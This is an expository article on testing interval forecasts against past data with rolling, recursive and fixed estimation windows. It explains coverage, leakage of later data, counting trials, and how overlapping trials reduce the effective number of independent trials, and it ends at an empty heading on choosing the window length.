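# Testing interval forecasts on past data: rolling estimation windows and overlapping trials

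## Interval forecasts and how a rolling test works

An interval forecast is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future value with a stated probability. An example is "Real GDP per person will grow by between 1 and 3 percent a year over the next five years, with probability 68 percent." A point forecast, such as "It will grow by 2 percent a year," doesn't indicate how wrong it may be. Ranges matter most for forecasts of the distant future. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, give the example of the US Social Security Administration, which projects several economic variables 75 years ahead under low-cost, intermediate and high-cost assumptions. People who rely on such a range will want to know how often similar ranges contained the outcome in the past.

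Forecasters usually test a method's ranges with a rolling test. They pick a past date, apply the method only to the data up to that date, and check whether what happened next fell inside the range. Then they move the date forward and repeat. Each date is a forecast origin, and the horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the end of the stretch that the forecast covers.

### Prediction intervals and coverage

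In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) argues for calling these ranges prediction intervals, although some textbooks call them confidence intervals. A confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown number, such as the true mean of a growth rate. A prediction interval concerns a future value that is still random when the forecaster issues the range. More data can shrink a confidence interval towards zero width but cannot remove the randomness in the future value.

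A confidence interval for a mean can be much narrower than a prediction interval. With 100 independent, normally distributed observations and a known standard deviation σ, a 68 percent confidence interval for the true mean, centred on the sample mean, has a half-width of σ/√100, or 0.10σ (the normal multiplier for 68 percent is almost exactly 1). The 68 percent prediction interval for the next observation has the same centre but a half-width of σ√(1 + 1/100), about 1.00σ. For the average of the next 20 observations, the half-width is σ√(1/20 + 1/100), about 0.24σ, and even unlimited data would not bring it below 0.22σ. If a forecaster used the confidence interval as a 68 percent range for average growth over the next 20 observations, it would contain the outcome only about a third of the time.

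That stated probability is the nominal coverage. To check it, the forecaster gives each trial (one origin's fit, interval and outcome) a hit indicator, equal to 1 if the outcome falls inside the interval and 0 if it does not. The empirical coverage is the average of these indicators over all P trials. If a method's 68 percent intervals have a 68 percent chance of containing their outcomes, the method is well calibrated, and its empirical coverage should be near 0.68, though it may differ by chance because the number of trials is limited.

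Nominal coverage alone does not determine where an interval lies. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that a 90 percent interval may leave 5 percent in each tail or divide the remaining 10 percent in infinitely many other ways. The examples below use equal-tailed intervals, so a 68 percent interval runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the forecast distribution. Lunsford and West use the same percentiles.

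Most forecasting methods come with a formula for the interval's width, but the intervals still need testing because, according to Chatfield, they tend to be too narrow. The formulas usually treat the fitted model as the true one. In practice, the forecaster has estimated the parameters and may have picked the wrong model, and conditions may have changed since the model was fitted. Errors on new data therefore typically have a larger variance than the residuals, which are the model's errors on the data used to fit it. Chatfield considers error in the parameter estimates usually the lesser problem, though it can also matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters at long horizons.

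### Autocorrelation, stationarity and long memory

The calculation above assumed independent observations, but observations in economic series are seldom independent. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own past. The simplest model of it is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value equals a constant α times the previous value plus a new random shock (leaving out the mean). Values k periods apart then have a correlation of α to the power k. Lunsford and West estimated α on about 150 years of annual data for up to 18 countries. Their median estimates were 0.10 for productivity growth, 0.24 for growth in GDP per person, 0.62 for consumer price inflation and 1.00 for long-term interest rates. These medians imply that values three years apart have a correlation of about 0.01 for growth in GDP per person and 0.24 for inflation. When autocorrelation is positive,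 the interval for a long average must be wider, because bad years come in runs and good years offset them less.

A series is stationary if its behaviour does not depend on the date. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, use the strict definition, which requires the joint distribution of the values in a stretch of any length to be the same wherever the stretch begins. Trends, seasonal patterns, changes in variance and sudden breaks all violate it. So does a random walk, which is the AR(1) with α equal to 1. Its shocks never fade, so the uncertainty about its future level keeps growing with the horizon. Forecasters often remove a trend by working with growth rates instead of levels.

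Stationarity matters for the test as well as for the forecast. An average of hits from 1975 and 2005 estimates a single probability only if the method had roughly the same chance of a hit in both years, and the average is a guide to the present only if that chance is still roughly the same.

Long memory is autocorrelation that fades so slowly that its sum over all lags is infinite. In an AR(1) with α = 0.6, the correlation is practically zero after 20 periods. In a typical long-memory series, the correlation at lag k might fall in proportion to k to the power −0.6, so a lag ten times as long still has a quarter of the correlation. In *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019) simulated both cases, each with 260 observations and a 90 percent interval for the average of the next 130. Intervals from one standard formula, based on the sample mean and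 an estimate of the variance, covered the outcome in 76 percent of 10,000 simulated trials under short memory and in 50 percent under long memory. They add that long memory is hard to tell apart from a structural break, although the two call for different forecasts.

A rolling test takes all its trials from a single historical series, whereas a simulation can generate a new, independent series for each trial.

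### Why the test is "pseudo" out-of-sample

Nobody can know today whether today's interval will contain its outcome. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe a second-best approach, which is to forecast as if from each of many past origins, using the same methodology proposed for use now, and average the results. The average estimates the expected accuracy of a forecast made now. Their argument is for squared errors of point forecasts, but it also applies to hits, the cases where an interval contains its outcome.

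Clark and McCracken take the term "pseudo out-of-sample" for this exercise from Stock and Watson's *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003). Stock and Watson illustrate it with a researcher who wants to forecast the first quarter of 1990. She estimates the model on data through the last quarter of 1989, forecasts as if it were still 1989, then moves ahead a quarter and repeats.

The test is out-of-sample because the fit at each origin leaves out the outcome being forecast. It is called "pseudo" out-of-sample partly because the outcomes already existed when someone chose the method. Lunsford and West's first origin for GDP growth is 1918, yet three of their six models come from a paper that Müller and Watson published in 2016. No forecaster in 1918 had those models, and the people who designed them knew what had happened in the twentieth century. The test is also "pseudo" because statistical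 offices revise GDP for years after first publishing it, so a file downloaded in 2015 does not hold the figures for 1971 that a forecaster saw in 1972.

In a genuine test, forecasters would publish intervals now and wait for the outcomes. With a five-year horizon, eight non-overlapping trials would take 40 years, so almost everyone simulates the test on past data instead and tries to keep hindsight out of it.

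### The procedure

The example used throughout has T = 272 quarterly observations, the sample size Chudý and colleagues give for post-war US macroeconomic series (68 years, from the first quarter of 1947 to the last of 2014). The series might be growth in GDP per person. The estimation window is R = 100 quarters, the horizon is h = 20 quarters, and at each origin the method produces a 68 percent interval for average growth over the next 20 quarters. The value of R is illustrative, and how to choose it is a separate subject.

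The observations are y(1), ..., y(T), the origin is t, and the spacing s is the number of periods between successive origins. The test runs as follows.

1. Before looking at any results, fix R, h, s, the nominal coverage, the target and the method, including the rules by which the method chooses its own settings. Set t = R.
2. Take the R most recent observations, y(t−R+1) to y(t), and fit the method on them.
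3. Issue the interval, with lower limit L(t) and upper limit U(t).
4. Compute the outcome, here the average of y(t+1) to y(t+h). Record the hit, the width U(t) − L(t), and the two limits and the outcome themselves.
5. Replace t by t + s. If the new t is no greater than T − h, go back to step 2.
6. Average the hits to get the empirical coverage, and average the widths.

In the example, the first fit uses data from 1947 to 1971, and the first interval is for average growth over 1972 to 1976. With s = 1, the next fit drops the first quarter of 1947 and adds the first quarter of 1972. The last possible origin is the end of 2009, because the outcome for any later origin would depend on data beyond 2014.

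The record should include each interval's width because a forecaster can raise coverage just by widening the intervals. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome. Recording the limits and the outcome also lets the forecaster check later how far outside the interval each miss fell.

### Rolling, recursive and fixed schemes

Step 2 describes the rolling scheme, in which the window keeps its length and moves forward with the origin. Clark and McCracken distinguish it from two others. In the recursive, or expanding, scheme, the window keeps its starting date and grows. In the fixed scheme, the forecaster estimates the parameters once, at the first origin, and reuses them at every later origin, but still uses new observations as inputs to the forecast.

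| Scheme | Observations in the fit at origin t | Fit at the first origin (t = 100) | Fit at the last origin (t = 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | t−99 to t | 1 to 100 | 153 to 252 |
| Recursive | 1 to t | 1 to 100 | 1 to 252 |
| Fixed | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |

The recursive scheme uses all the data available at each origin, which helps when the series is short. But in the example its last fit uses two and a half times as much data as its first, so its hits come from a method whose precision changes during the test. The rolling scheme uses the same amount of data for every fit and drops the oldest observations, but its estimates are noisier. The fixed scheme mainly saves computing time, but by the last origin in the example its parameters are 38 years old. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that users of classical statistical models usually refit at each origin, whereas machine-learning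 practitioners more often feed new data to a trained model and retrain it only occasionally, which is closer to the fixed scheme.

Different fields use different names for tests with a moving origin, including *sliding window*, *walk-forward*, *time series cross-validation* and *prequential evaluation*. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) moves an initial window [0, w] to [s, w+s] in its sliding version and extends it to [0, w+s] in its expanding version. A "fixed origin" evaluation is easily confused with the fixed scheme, but it has a single origin and so yields only one trial for each horizon. With one trial, empirical coverage is either 0 or 100 percent, and the result depends on the phase of the business cycle that followed the origin.

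### One future value or an average

The target can be a single future value, y(t+h), or the average of the next h values. Stock and Watson measure growth over eight quarters as 50 times the logarithm of GDP(t+8)/GDP(t). This is the average of the eight quarterly growth rates, expressed at an annual rate, and it depends only on the level of GDP at the start and end. An interval for average growth over 20 quarters is therefore also an interval for the level of GDP five years ahead. For interest rates, the average over 20 quarters and the rate in the twentieth quarter are separate quantities, and the average is usually easier to predict because some of the swings cancel.

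An interval for an average also differs from a set of intervals for the separate quarters. Chatfield warns about a similar case, in which a firm forecasts monthly sales. If the firm puts a 95 percent interval around each of the next 12 months, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is far above 5 percent. It would be 46 percent if the months were independent.

A forecaster can produce an interval for an average in two ways, and Chudý and colleagues tried both. One is to fit a model to the quarterly series and average its forecasts. The other is to turn the window into overlapping 20-quarter averages (a window of 100 quarters contains 81 of them) and fit a model to those. They found that the literature had not settled which is better. The second method, however, can let future data into the fit.

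### How later information leaks in

Stock and Watson state that all model selection and estimation must use only data from before the forecast. This rule gives the test its value, but it is easy to break without noticing because the later data sit in the same file. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a rolling test legitimately uses the outcomes of earlier forecasts to fit the model for later ones, so an outsider has trouble seeing whether any outcomes were used too early.

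Revised data break the rule before any modelling starts, because they contain information that was not available at the forecast origin. A real-time data set avoids this by storing every vintage of a series, which is the whole series as it stood on a given publication date. Clark and McCracken mention the archives at the Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis. At each origin, the method receives only the vintage of that date. The forecaster must still decide which vintage counts as the outcome, and Stock and Watson use the final one as the best estimate of what actually happened. The problem hardly arises for asset prices, which are not revised. For some other series, past vintages are unavailable. Lunsford and West use data going back to the 1870s in a single, current vintage, and they state that their analysis sets revisions aside.

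A test can get timing wrong even when its data are never revised. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs summarise the whole current day. It cannot run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five can only use it as a same-day model. The remedy is to date every input by when it became available and to count the horizon from that time.

Transformations are a more common way for later data to influence the estimation windows. If the analyst smooths, decomposes or normalises the full series before starting the test, every window is affected. A centred moving average, for example, makes the smoothed value for late 1971 depend on growth in 1972. The analyst should redo each transformation inside each window, using only that window's data, even where this takes much more computing.

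The same goes for the choice of model. Suppose the analyst finds that an autoregression with four lags fits the 272 quarters best, and then tests that model from 1971 onwards. Even if the parameters at each origin are estimated only from earlier data, the number of lags was chosen using the quarters being forecast. The analyst has to repeat the search for the best model at every origin, as part of step 2. Chudý and colleagues did this for their parametric models, selecting orders and estimating parameters anew each time. But they allowed a mild and probably common form of hindsight for one family of intervals, where they fixed in advance how strongly to difference each series (a transformation that removes persistence). For squared stock returns, they took the value from a 2003 study, although their trials begin in the 1920s.

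The subtlest leak comes from training targets that extend past the origin. Many methods learn from pairs that match the information at quarter i with average growth over quarters i+1 to i+20. At origin 100, the last pair whose average is complete has i = 80. If the analyst computes all the pairs on the full series and then takes the first 100 as the window, the pairs from i = 81 to i = 100 include growth from after the origin, and the target in the last pair is the outcome that the interval is supposed to cover. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) studies this error in neural networks, where it arises when people build the input-output sequences before they split the data. The analyst can avoid it by splitting the data first and ending the fit h periods (here 20) before the origin, as the sums in Clark and McCracken's estimation formulas do.

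When a method learns from many series at once, they all need the same calendar cut-off. Otherwise a model that is supposed to be forecasting from 2019 can learn the effects of the pandemic from a series that runs through 2020.

The problem is harder to avoid with large pretrained models, because the past outcomes may already be in their weights. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the test data does not remove it. It is also hard to detect, since a suspiciously small error may only mean that the series is smooth or that the model generalises well. The safest remedy is to use forecast origins later than the end of the model's training data. With a horizon of 20 quarters, the first trial then takes five years to complete.

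An analyst can catch most mechanical leaks of later data into a forecast by choosing an origin, overwriting every later observation with arbitrary numbers, and rerunning the whole pipeline, including the transformations. If the interval at that origin changes, the pipeline used later data to produce it. This check cannot detect the influence of what the analyst remembers about the later data.

### Counting the trials

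The number of trials follows from steps 1 and 5. The first origin is R. The last origin can be no later than T − h, because the outcome needs h further observations. The distance between these two dates is T − R − h, and steps of length s fit into it floor((T − R − h)/s) times, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Adding the first trial gives

P = floor((T − R − h)/s) + 1,

provided that T is at least R + h. The count is the same under all three schemes, with R as the length of the first window.

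In the running example, T − R − h = 272 − 100 − 20 = 152. With s = 1 there are 153 trials. With s = 20 there are floor(7.6) + 1 = 8, at origins 100, 120 and so on up to 240. The last outcome ends at quarter 260, which leaves the final 12 quarters unused.

Published tests fit the formula. Lunsford and West have 150 years of GDP growth and a first window of 48 years. With s = 1 this gives 93 trials at a horizon of 10 years, 78 at 25 years and 53 at 50 years, as they report. Setting s equal to h gives 10, 4 and 2, which match their figures for the maximum number of trials without overlap. Shang (2025), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts*, runs a recursive test on Australian mortality from 1921 to 2020 with a first window of 80 years. This gives 20 trials at a horizon of one year and one trial at 20 years. Notation differs between papers. Clark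 and McCracken use P for the number of observations after the first window, so they write the number of forecasts as P − h + 1 (with τ in place of h).

### What successive trials share

The example has 153 trials or 8, depending on how much data the trials are allowed to share. The estimation windows of consecutive trials share R − s observations if s < R, and their target periods share h − s if s < h.

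| Spacing s | Trials | Quarters shared by consecutive windows | Quarters shared by consecutive targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 99 | 19 |
| 10 | 16 | 90 | 10 |
| 20 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Overlapping windows make consecutive intervals similar. When the origin moves from 100 to 101, the mean of the window changes by one hundredth of the difference between y(101) and y(1), so an interval centred on that mean barely moves. Consecutive outcomes are also similar, because their target periods overlap. The first outcome is the average over quarters 101 to 120 and the next is the average over quarters 102 to 121, so they differ by one twentieth of the difference between y(121) and y(101). Even if those two quarters differ by 4 percentage points, the outcome shifts by only 0.2 points. A miss at one origin is therefore very likely to be followed by a miss at the next, and 153 overlapping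 trials provide much less evidence than 153 independent ones would.

Spacing the origins h periods apart keeps the targets from overlapping, but most of the overlap between windows remains. Chudý and colleagues used this spacing in their test on daily financial data, with 260-day windows. At their longest horizon, 130 days, consecutive windows still share half their observations. In the running example, separating the windows as well would require s = 100 and leave only two trials.

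Even then the trials would be connected, because the outcome of one trial becomes fitting data for later ones. With s = 20, quarters 101 to 120 are the target of the first trial and are then in the estimation windows of the next five. This doesn't leak future information, since a forecaster at quarter 120 would have known those outcomes. But a turbulent stretch that causes a miss in the first trial will also tend to widen later intervals, making later misses less likely.

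## How overlap reduces the number of independent trials

The amount of evidence in the running example's 153 overlapping trials depends on how strongly their hits are correlated. This correlation comes from the forecast errors.

### Errors that share future shocks

Suppose the forecaster knows the true AR(1) model of a series and uses it to forecast the single value y(t+h). The only thing the forecaster cannot know at origin t is the shocks still to come. Writing ε for a shock, the forecast error is

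e(t) = ε(t+h) + α ε(t+h−1) + ... + α^(h−1) ε(t+1).

The error of the forecast issued k periods later consists of the shocks from t+k+1 to t+k+h. If k is smaller than h, this error shares h − k shocks with the error of the forecast issued at t, so the two are correlated (unless α is 0). If k is h or more, they share no shocks and are uncorrelated. The errors of correct h-step forecasts are therefore correlated only up to lag h − 1.

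*Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates* (Hansen and Hodrick, 1980) made this result standard in econometrics. A forward rate is a price agreed today for currency delivered later, so economists can treat it as a forecast of the future exchange rate. They usually observe it much more often than once per horizon. The follow-up paper, *Risk Averse Speculation in the Forward Foreign Exchange Market* (Hansen and Hodrick, 1983), used forward rates for delivery in 30 days, observed twice a week. The horizon spanned nine observations, so the errors of correct forecasts would be correlated up to lag eight.

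Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, show that the result also holds approximately for nonlinear autoregressions whose behaviour changes over time, and they build an interval method on it. They also explain that forecasts can be optimal even though their errors are correlated, because a forecaster who could predict an error from information available at the origin would already have used that information to improve the forecast.

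Forecasts that are not optimal can have errors correlated at any lag. González-Coya and Perron (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests*, give the example of a forecaster who corrects each forecast by a fixed fraction of the latest error. If the series is a random walk with added noise, the errors follow an AR(1), so their correlation shrinks as the lag grows but never reaches zero. Spacing the origins h periods apart therefore removes all the correlation only if the forecasts are optimal.

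### Averages compared with single values

The correlation is easiest to calculate for the average of the next h values of an uncorrelated series with a known mean. The forecast is then the mean itself, and the error is the average of h independent shocks, each with variance σ². Its variance is σ²/h. Two errors k periods apart share h − k shocks, and each shared shock adds σ²/h² to their covariance, so the covariance is (h − k)σ²/h². Dividing by the variance gives

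r(k) = 1 − k/h for k < h, and 0 otherwise.

With h = 20, the correlation between errors is 0.95 when they are one quarter apart and 0.50 when they are ten quarters apart. The series is completely unpredictable, so all of this correlation comes from the quarters that the averages share.

Forecast errors for a single future value of the same series are independent, however long the horizon. The error at origin t is ε(t+h), and the error at origin t+1 is ε(t+h+1), which is a different shock. A forecaster who predicts the value 20 quarters ahead at each of 153 origins therefore has 153 independent errors, even though the 20-quarter stretches between origin and outcome overlap almost completely from one origin to the next.

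Most series lie between these cases. For single values from an AR(1), the formula for e(t) gives a correlation at lag k of α^k (1 − α^(2(h−k))) / (1 − α^(2h)). If α is well below 1 and the horizon is long, this is close to α^k, the autocorrelation of the series itself. For growth in GDP per person, that autocorrelation fades within a few years. As α approaches 1, the correlation approaches 1 − k/h, because the level of a random walk is the sum of all its past shocks. A test of intervals for the level of GDP five years ahead therefore has the same overlap problem as a test of intervals for average growth over those five years, because the two are the same forecast in different units.

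### The variance of empirical coverage

Write I(t) for the hit indicator at origin t, and suppose that every trial has the same probability p of a hit. Each indicator then has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ(k) be the correlation between hits k trials apart. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and among P trials there are P − k pairs that lie k apart. Each pair counts twice. Dividing by P² gives the variance of the empirical coverage:

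Var = [p(1 − p)/P] × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/P) ρ(k)],

where k runs from 1 to P − 1. The factor in front is the usual formula for independent trials, and the second bracket is the correction for dependence. The effective number of independent trials is P divided by that bracket, because this many independent trials would produce the same variance. With many trials, the weights 1 − k/P approach 1 at every lag that matters, and p(1 − p) times the bracket becomes the long-run variance of the hits.

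The formula applies to the mean of any correlated data, and people have rediscovered it many times. *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) traces it to at least 1935 and lists about ten names for the effective number, many of them from meteorology. The effective number is never below 1, and it approaches 1 when all the observations move together. It can exceed the actual number of observations if some of the correlations are negative.

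For the average forecast error in the running example, the correlations 1 − k/h make the bracket roughly equal to h. Zięba gives the corresponding result for a moving average of m uncorrelated numbers, where n observations have an effective number of about n/m. By this rule, 153 overlapping trials would be worth about 8 independent ones, no more than the number of trials without overlap. But empirical coverage is an average of hits, which are less correlated than errors.

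### Why hits are less correlated than errors

If the interval is symmetric around the correct centre, whether a trial is a hit depends only on the size of the error. The size of the last error therefore helps to predict whether the next trial is a hit, but its sign does not. The sizes of two errors are less correlated than the errors themselves.

For normally distributed errors, the relation is exact. Measure errors in units of their standard deviation, and let the interval contain the errors between a and b. If two errors have correlation r, the covariance of their hits is a power series,

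Cov = c₁² r + c₂² r²/2 + c₃² r³/6 + ...,

with c₁ = φ(a) − φ(b) and c₂ = aφ(a) − bφ(b), where φ is the standard normal density. The later coefficients come from the Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to the normal distribution. In a centred symmetric interval a = −b, so φ(a) equals φ(b) and the term in r vanishes. A lemma in *Hurst exponent estimation of locally self-similar Gaussian processes using sample quantiles* gives all the coefficients for this case and shows that every odd one is zero. For a 68 percent interval, dividing by p(1 − p) yields

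ρ = 0.54 r² + 0.18 r⁴ + 0.06 r⁶ + ...

The coefficients are never negative, and they add up to 1 because identical errors produce identical hits. The correlation of the hits therefore cannot exceed r².

| Quarters between origins | Target quarters in common | Correlation of errors | Correlation of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
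| 15 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing ρ(k) with its upper limit (1 − k/h)² gives an upper bound on the bracket of 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/h)² = 2h/3 + 1/(3h), or about two thirds of the horizon h. With h = 20, the bound is 13.4, so the effective number of trials is at least 11.

### The running example

The full calculation uses the exact correlation of the hits at each of the 19 lags. It assumes that growth is independent across quarters and normally distributed, and that the forecaster knows its mean and variance. The 68 percent interval is then the mean plus or minus 0.99 standard deviations of a 20-quarter average.

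The hit correlations at lags 1 to 19 add up to 4.17. The weights 1 − k/153 reduce the sum to 4.03, so the bracket is 1 + 2 × 4.03, or about 9.1. The effective number of trials is 153/9.1, which is about 17, and the standard error of the empirical coverage is √(0.68 × 0.32/17), about 0.11.

| Way of counting | Number of trials used in the formula | Standard error of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 153 overlapping trials, treated as independent | 153 | 0.04 |
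| 153 overlapping trials, allowing for the correlation | 17 | 0.11 |
| 8 trials without overlap | 8 | 0.16 |

Suppose the test finds an empirical coverage of 55 percent. An analyst who treats the 153 trials as independent would calculate a shortfall of more than three standard errors and conclude that the intervals are too narrow. With the correct standard error, the shortfall is 1.1 standard errors, which happens often even when the intervals are wide enough.

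The width of the interval makes little difference to the effective number. For 90 percent intervals, the same calculation gives an effective number of 16 and a standard error of 0.07. The standard error is smaller because p(1 − p) is smaller.

Hits are more strongly correlated when the interval is off-centre, because the sign of the error then matters. If the centre is too high, runs of low outcomes produce runs of misses, while runs of high outcomes produce hits. In the power series, φ(a) and φ(b) are no longer equal, so the term in r is no longer zero. If the centre is off by half a standard deviation of the forecast error, coverage falls from 68 to 62 percent and the effective number falls from 17 to about 15. With an error of a full standard deviation, coverage is 47 percent and the effective number is about 12.

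This is a general property of such series. *Hermite rank, power rank and the generalized Weierstrass transform* (2016) proves that the absence of the first-order term is unstable, meaning that a slight shift in level can restore it. In practice no interval has exactly the right centre, so 17 is somewhat optimistic. The first-order term is also present when the analyst counts misses on only one side, for example to check whether 16 percent of outcomes lie above the upper limit.

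### Overlap does not make average coverage less precise

The overlapping estimate has a smaller standard error than the non-overlapping one, 0.11 against 0.16. A simple argument shows that it will hardly ever be less precise, whatever the distribution of the data, so the table above is not a reason to avoid overlap.

The 153 trials can be split by origin into 20 sets. The first has origins 100, 120, 140 and so on, and the second has origins 101, 121, 141 and so on. No two trials in the same set have overlapping targets. Thirteen of the sets contain eight trials and seven contain seven. Each set gives an estimate of coverage, and the estimate from all 153 trials is the average of these 20 estimates, weighted by set size.

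The variance of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the variances, because the covariance of two estimates cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, which cannot exceed the average of their variances. So the overlapping estimate is at least as precise as a typical estimate without overlap. The two would be equally precise only if the 20 estimates always moved together, which they don't because each set starts in a different quarter and divides history differently.

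If the hits within each set are uncorrelated, the bound is h × p(1 − p)/P. The effective number is then at least P/h, which is 7.65 here, and the actual value of 17 is well above that. This minimum is slightly below 8 because some sets have only seven trials. The argument itself needs no assumption about correlation, so it also covers the kinds of dependence described below.

Hansen and Hodrick proved in their 1980 paper that, in large samples, using all the data with corrected standard errors is better than thinning out the data until the errors are uncorrelated and then applying the ordinary formulas for standard errors. Thinning would have reduced the 512 observations in their 1983 application to about 57.

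Adding more origins increases the effective number of trials only up to a limit. With origins every 10 quarters instead of every 20, the effective number in the running example rises from 8 to about 12.5, and with origins every quarter it reaches 17. If daily growth figures were available, daily origins would leave it at about 17. Zięba shows that whenever someone samples a process more and more densely over a fixed length of time, the effective number of observations approaches a finite value, even though the actual number grows without limit.

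Empirical coverage benefits from overlap because it is an average, and dependence between the hits changes only the variance of an average, not its expected value. Overlap can bias other statistics. In *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) derive the small-sample bias of regressions that predict outcomes many periods ahead, and find more bias with overlapping data than without, even though overlap provides more observations.

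Overlap can also bias estimates of tail risk. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, study how banks estimate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, from about 250 overlapping ten-day returns. They find that the overlap systematically lowers the estimates, so banks hold too little capital. Interval limits derived from overlapping past outcomes could have a similar bias, which is a separate problem from how precisely a test measures coverage.

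Counting P trials as if they were independent makes a coverage test unreliable. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) avoid this mistake in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*. They tested whether Google searches help predict the course of the pandemic, using 400-day windows that move forward one day at a time. They had 435 windows for searches for "covid test" and the share of tests that came back positive. In 72 percent of these, adding the search data raised their measure of how the distribution of forecast errors changes with the horizon.

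If the 435 windows were independent, 72 percent would be about nine standard errors above one half. But the series covers 834 days, which is only enough for two windows that don't overlap. Velichko and Mahmoud point out that neighbouring windows share 399 of their 400 days. They use the percentage to describe how persistent the effect was over the period, and state that it is not a count of independent replications and is not suitable for a binomial test. Reports of other overlapping interval tests can treat the share of hits the same way and add the effective number of independent trials.

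### Shared estimation windows

The dependence discussed so far comes only from overlapping targets, which Aichele and colleagues distinguish from dependence already present in the data. In a rolling test, overlapping estimation windows may also create dependence. Two 100-quarter windows still share 80 quarters when their origins are 20 quarters apart.

The centres of the intervals are certainly correlated. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) shows that the formula 1 − k/h also applies to means over moving windows of independent data, with the length of the window in place of h. Two 100-quarter windows that start 20 quarters apart therefore have means with a correlation of 0.80. A window with an unusually high mean would probably cause errors in the same direction for many trials.

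With independent data, however, another effect cancels this one. The forecast error is the outcome minus the window mean. If two origins are k quarters apart, with k between 20 and 100, their windows share 100 − k quarters, which adds (100 − k)σ²/10,000 to the covariance of the errors. But the later window also contains the whole outcome of the earlier trial, which subtracts σ²/100. The covariance is therefore −kσ²/10,000, which is slightly negative.

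A high outcome in one trial raises the centre of later intervals and so makes later errors lower. The error variance is 0.06σ², and the correlation between errors is −0.03 at 20 quarters and −0.17 at 100 quarters. The hits depend on the squares of these small correlations, so repeating the calculation with an estimated mean lowers the effective number of trials only from 17 to about 16.

This cancellation requires stable data and moving windows. If average growth falls permanently, every window that still includes the earlier years gives an interval centred too high, and the misses can continue for many years. In the fixed scheme, the forecaster never updates the initial estimates, so all the trials share the same estimation error.

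*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) gives the variance of the empirical coverage when a forecaster sets the interval width once, from n past errors, and then counts hits over the next m periods. It equals the long-run variance of the hits times (1/n + 1/m). A longer test reduces only the 1/m term, and when n equals m, the error in the width doubles the variance.

### Volatility clustering and long memory

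Many economic and financial series have calm and turbulent spells. In such a series, forecast errors can be uncorrelated while their sizes are strongly correlated, and whether an interval contains the outcome depends on the size of the error. If the interval is equally wide in calm and turbulent spells, its misses will cluster in the turbulent ones. Spacing the forecast origins h periods apart does not prevent this if the turbulence lasts longer than h periods.

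Zhai and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of two standard models of changing volatility, ARCH and stochastic volatility. They used 90 percent intervals and new outcomes in every trial, so overlap did not affect the results. In samples of about 500,000, the standard deviation of the empirical coverage was 1.40 times the value for independent data under ARCH and 1.97 times under stochastic volatility. The effective number of trials was therefore about half the actual number under ARCH and a quarter under stochastic volatility. An analyst who assumed independence and tested at the 5 percent level would have rejected correct intervals 16 percent of the time under ARCH and 32 percent under stochastic volatility.

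Intervals that widen and narrow with volatility remove much of this dependence. If each interval has the right coverage given everything known at its origin, then hits h or more periods apart are uncorrelated, because the result of the earlier trial is already known at the later origin and does not change the probability of a hit there. Volatility clustering therefore lowers the effective number of trials only to the extent that the method fails to allow for it.

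Long memory is harder to deal with because the correlation extends over the whole sample. In the earlier example, the series' correlation at lag k falls in proportion to k to the power −0.6, and the intervals are centred on its long-run mean. Adjacent averages that do not overlap have a correlation of about 0.32, which hardly changes with their length when the averages are long. Lengthening the spacing along with the horizon therefore doesn't help.

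The squaring of correlations partly helps here too. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the correlation of normal errors with long memory falls like k to the power −c, the correlation of the hits from a centred symmetric interval falls like k to the power −2c. With c = 0.6, the exponent for the hits is −1.2, so their correlations have a finite sum and the effective number of trials grows in proportion to P, as usual. For adjacent averages with a correlation of 0.32, the hits have a correlation of only 0.06. But if the interval has the wrong centre, the first-order term returns and the hits have long memory too.

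When c is below 0.5, the hits have long memory even if the centre is right, so the effective number of independent trials grows more slowly than P. In the most persistent case that Zhai and colleagues highlight, c is 0.2, and the typical gap between empirical and nominal coverage shrinks in proportion to the sample size raised to the power −0.2. Halving the gap then takes 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times for independent trials.

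Simulations of this case used about a million observations to set the interval width and another million to test it. The central 95 percent of the empirical coverages ran from 84.3 to 94.0 percent, for a nominal coverage of 90 percent. With independent data, about 300 observations for each purpose would have given a range that wide.

Persistence in real series can be strong enough to change a test's conclusion. In hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, Zhai and colleagues found that intervals with a nominal coverage of 90 percent had an empirical coverage of about 91.2 percent. A test that ignores the order of the observations rejected the nominal value, but their test, which allows for long memory, did not.

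## Choosing the length of the estimation window

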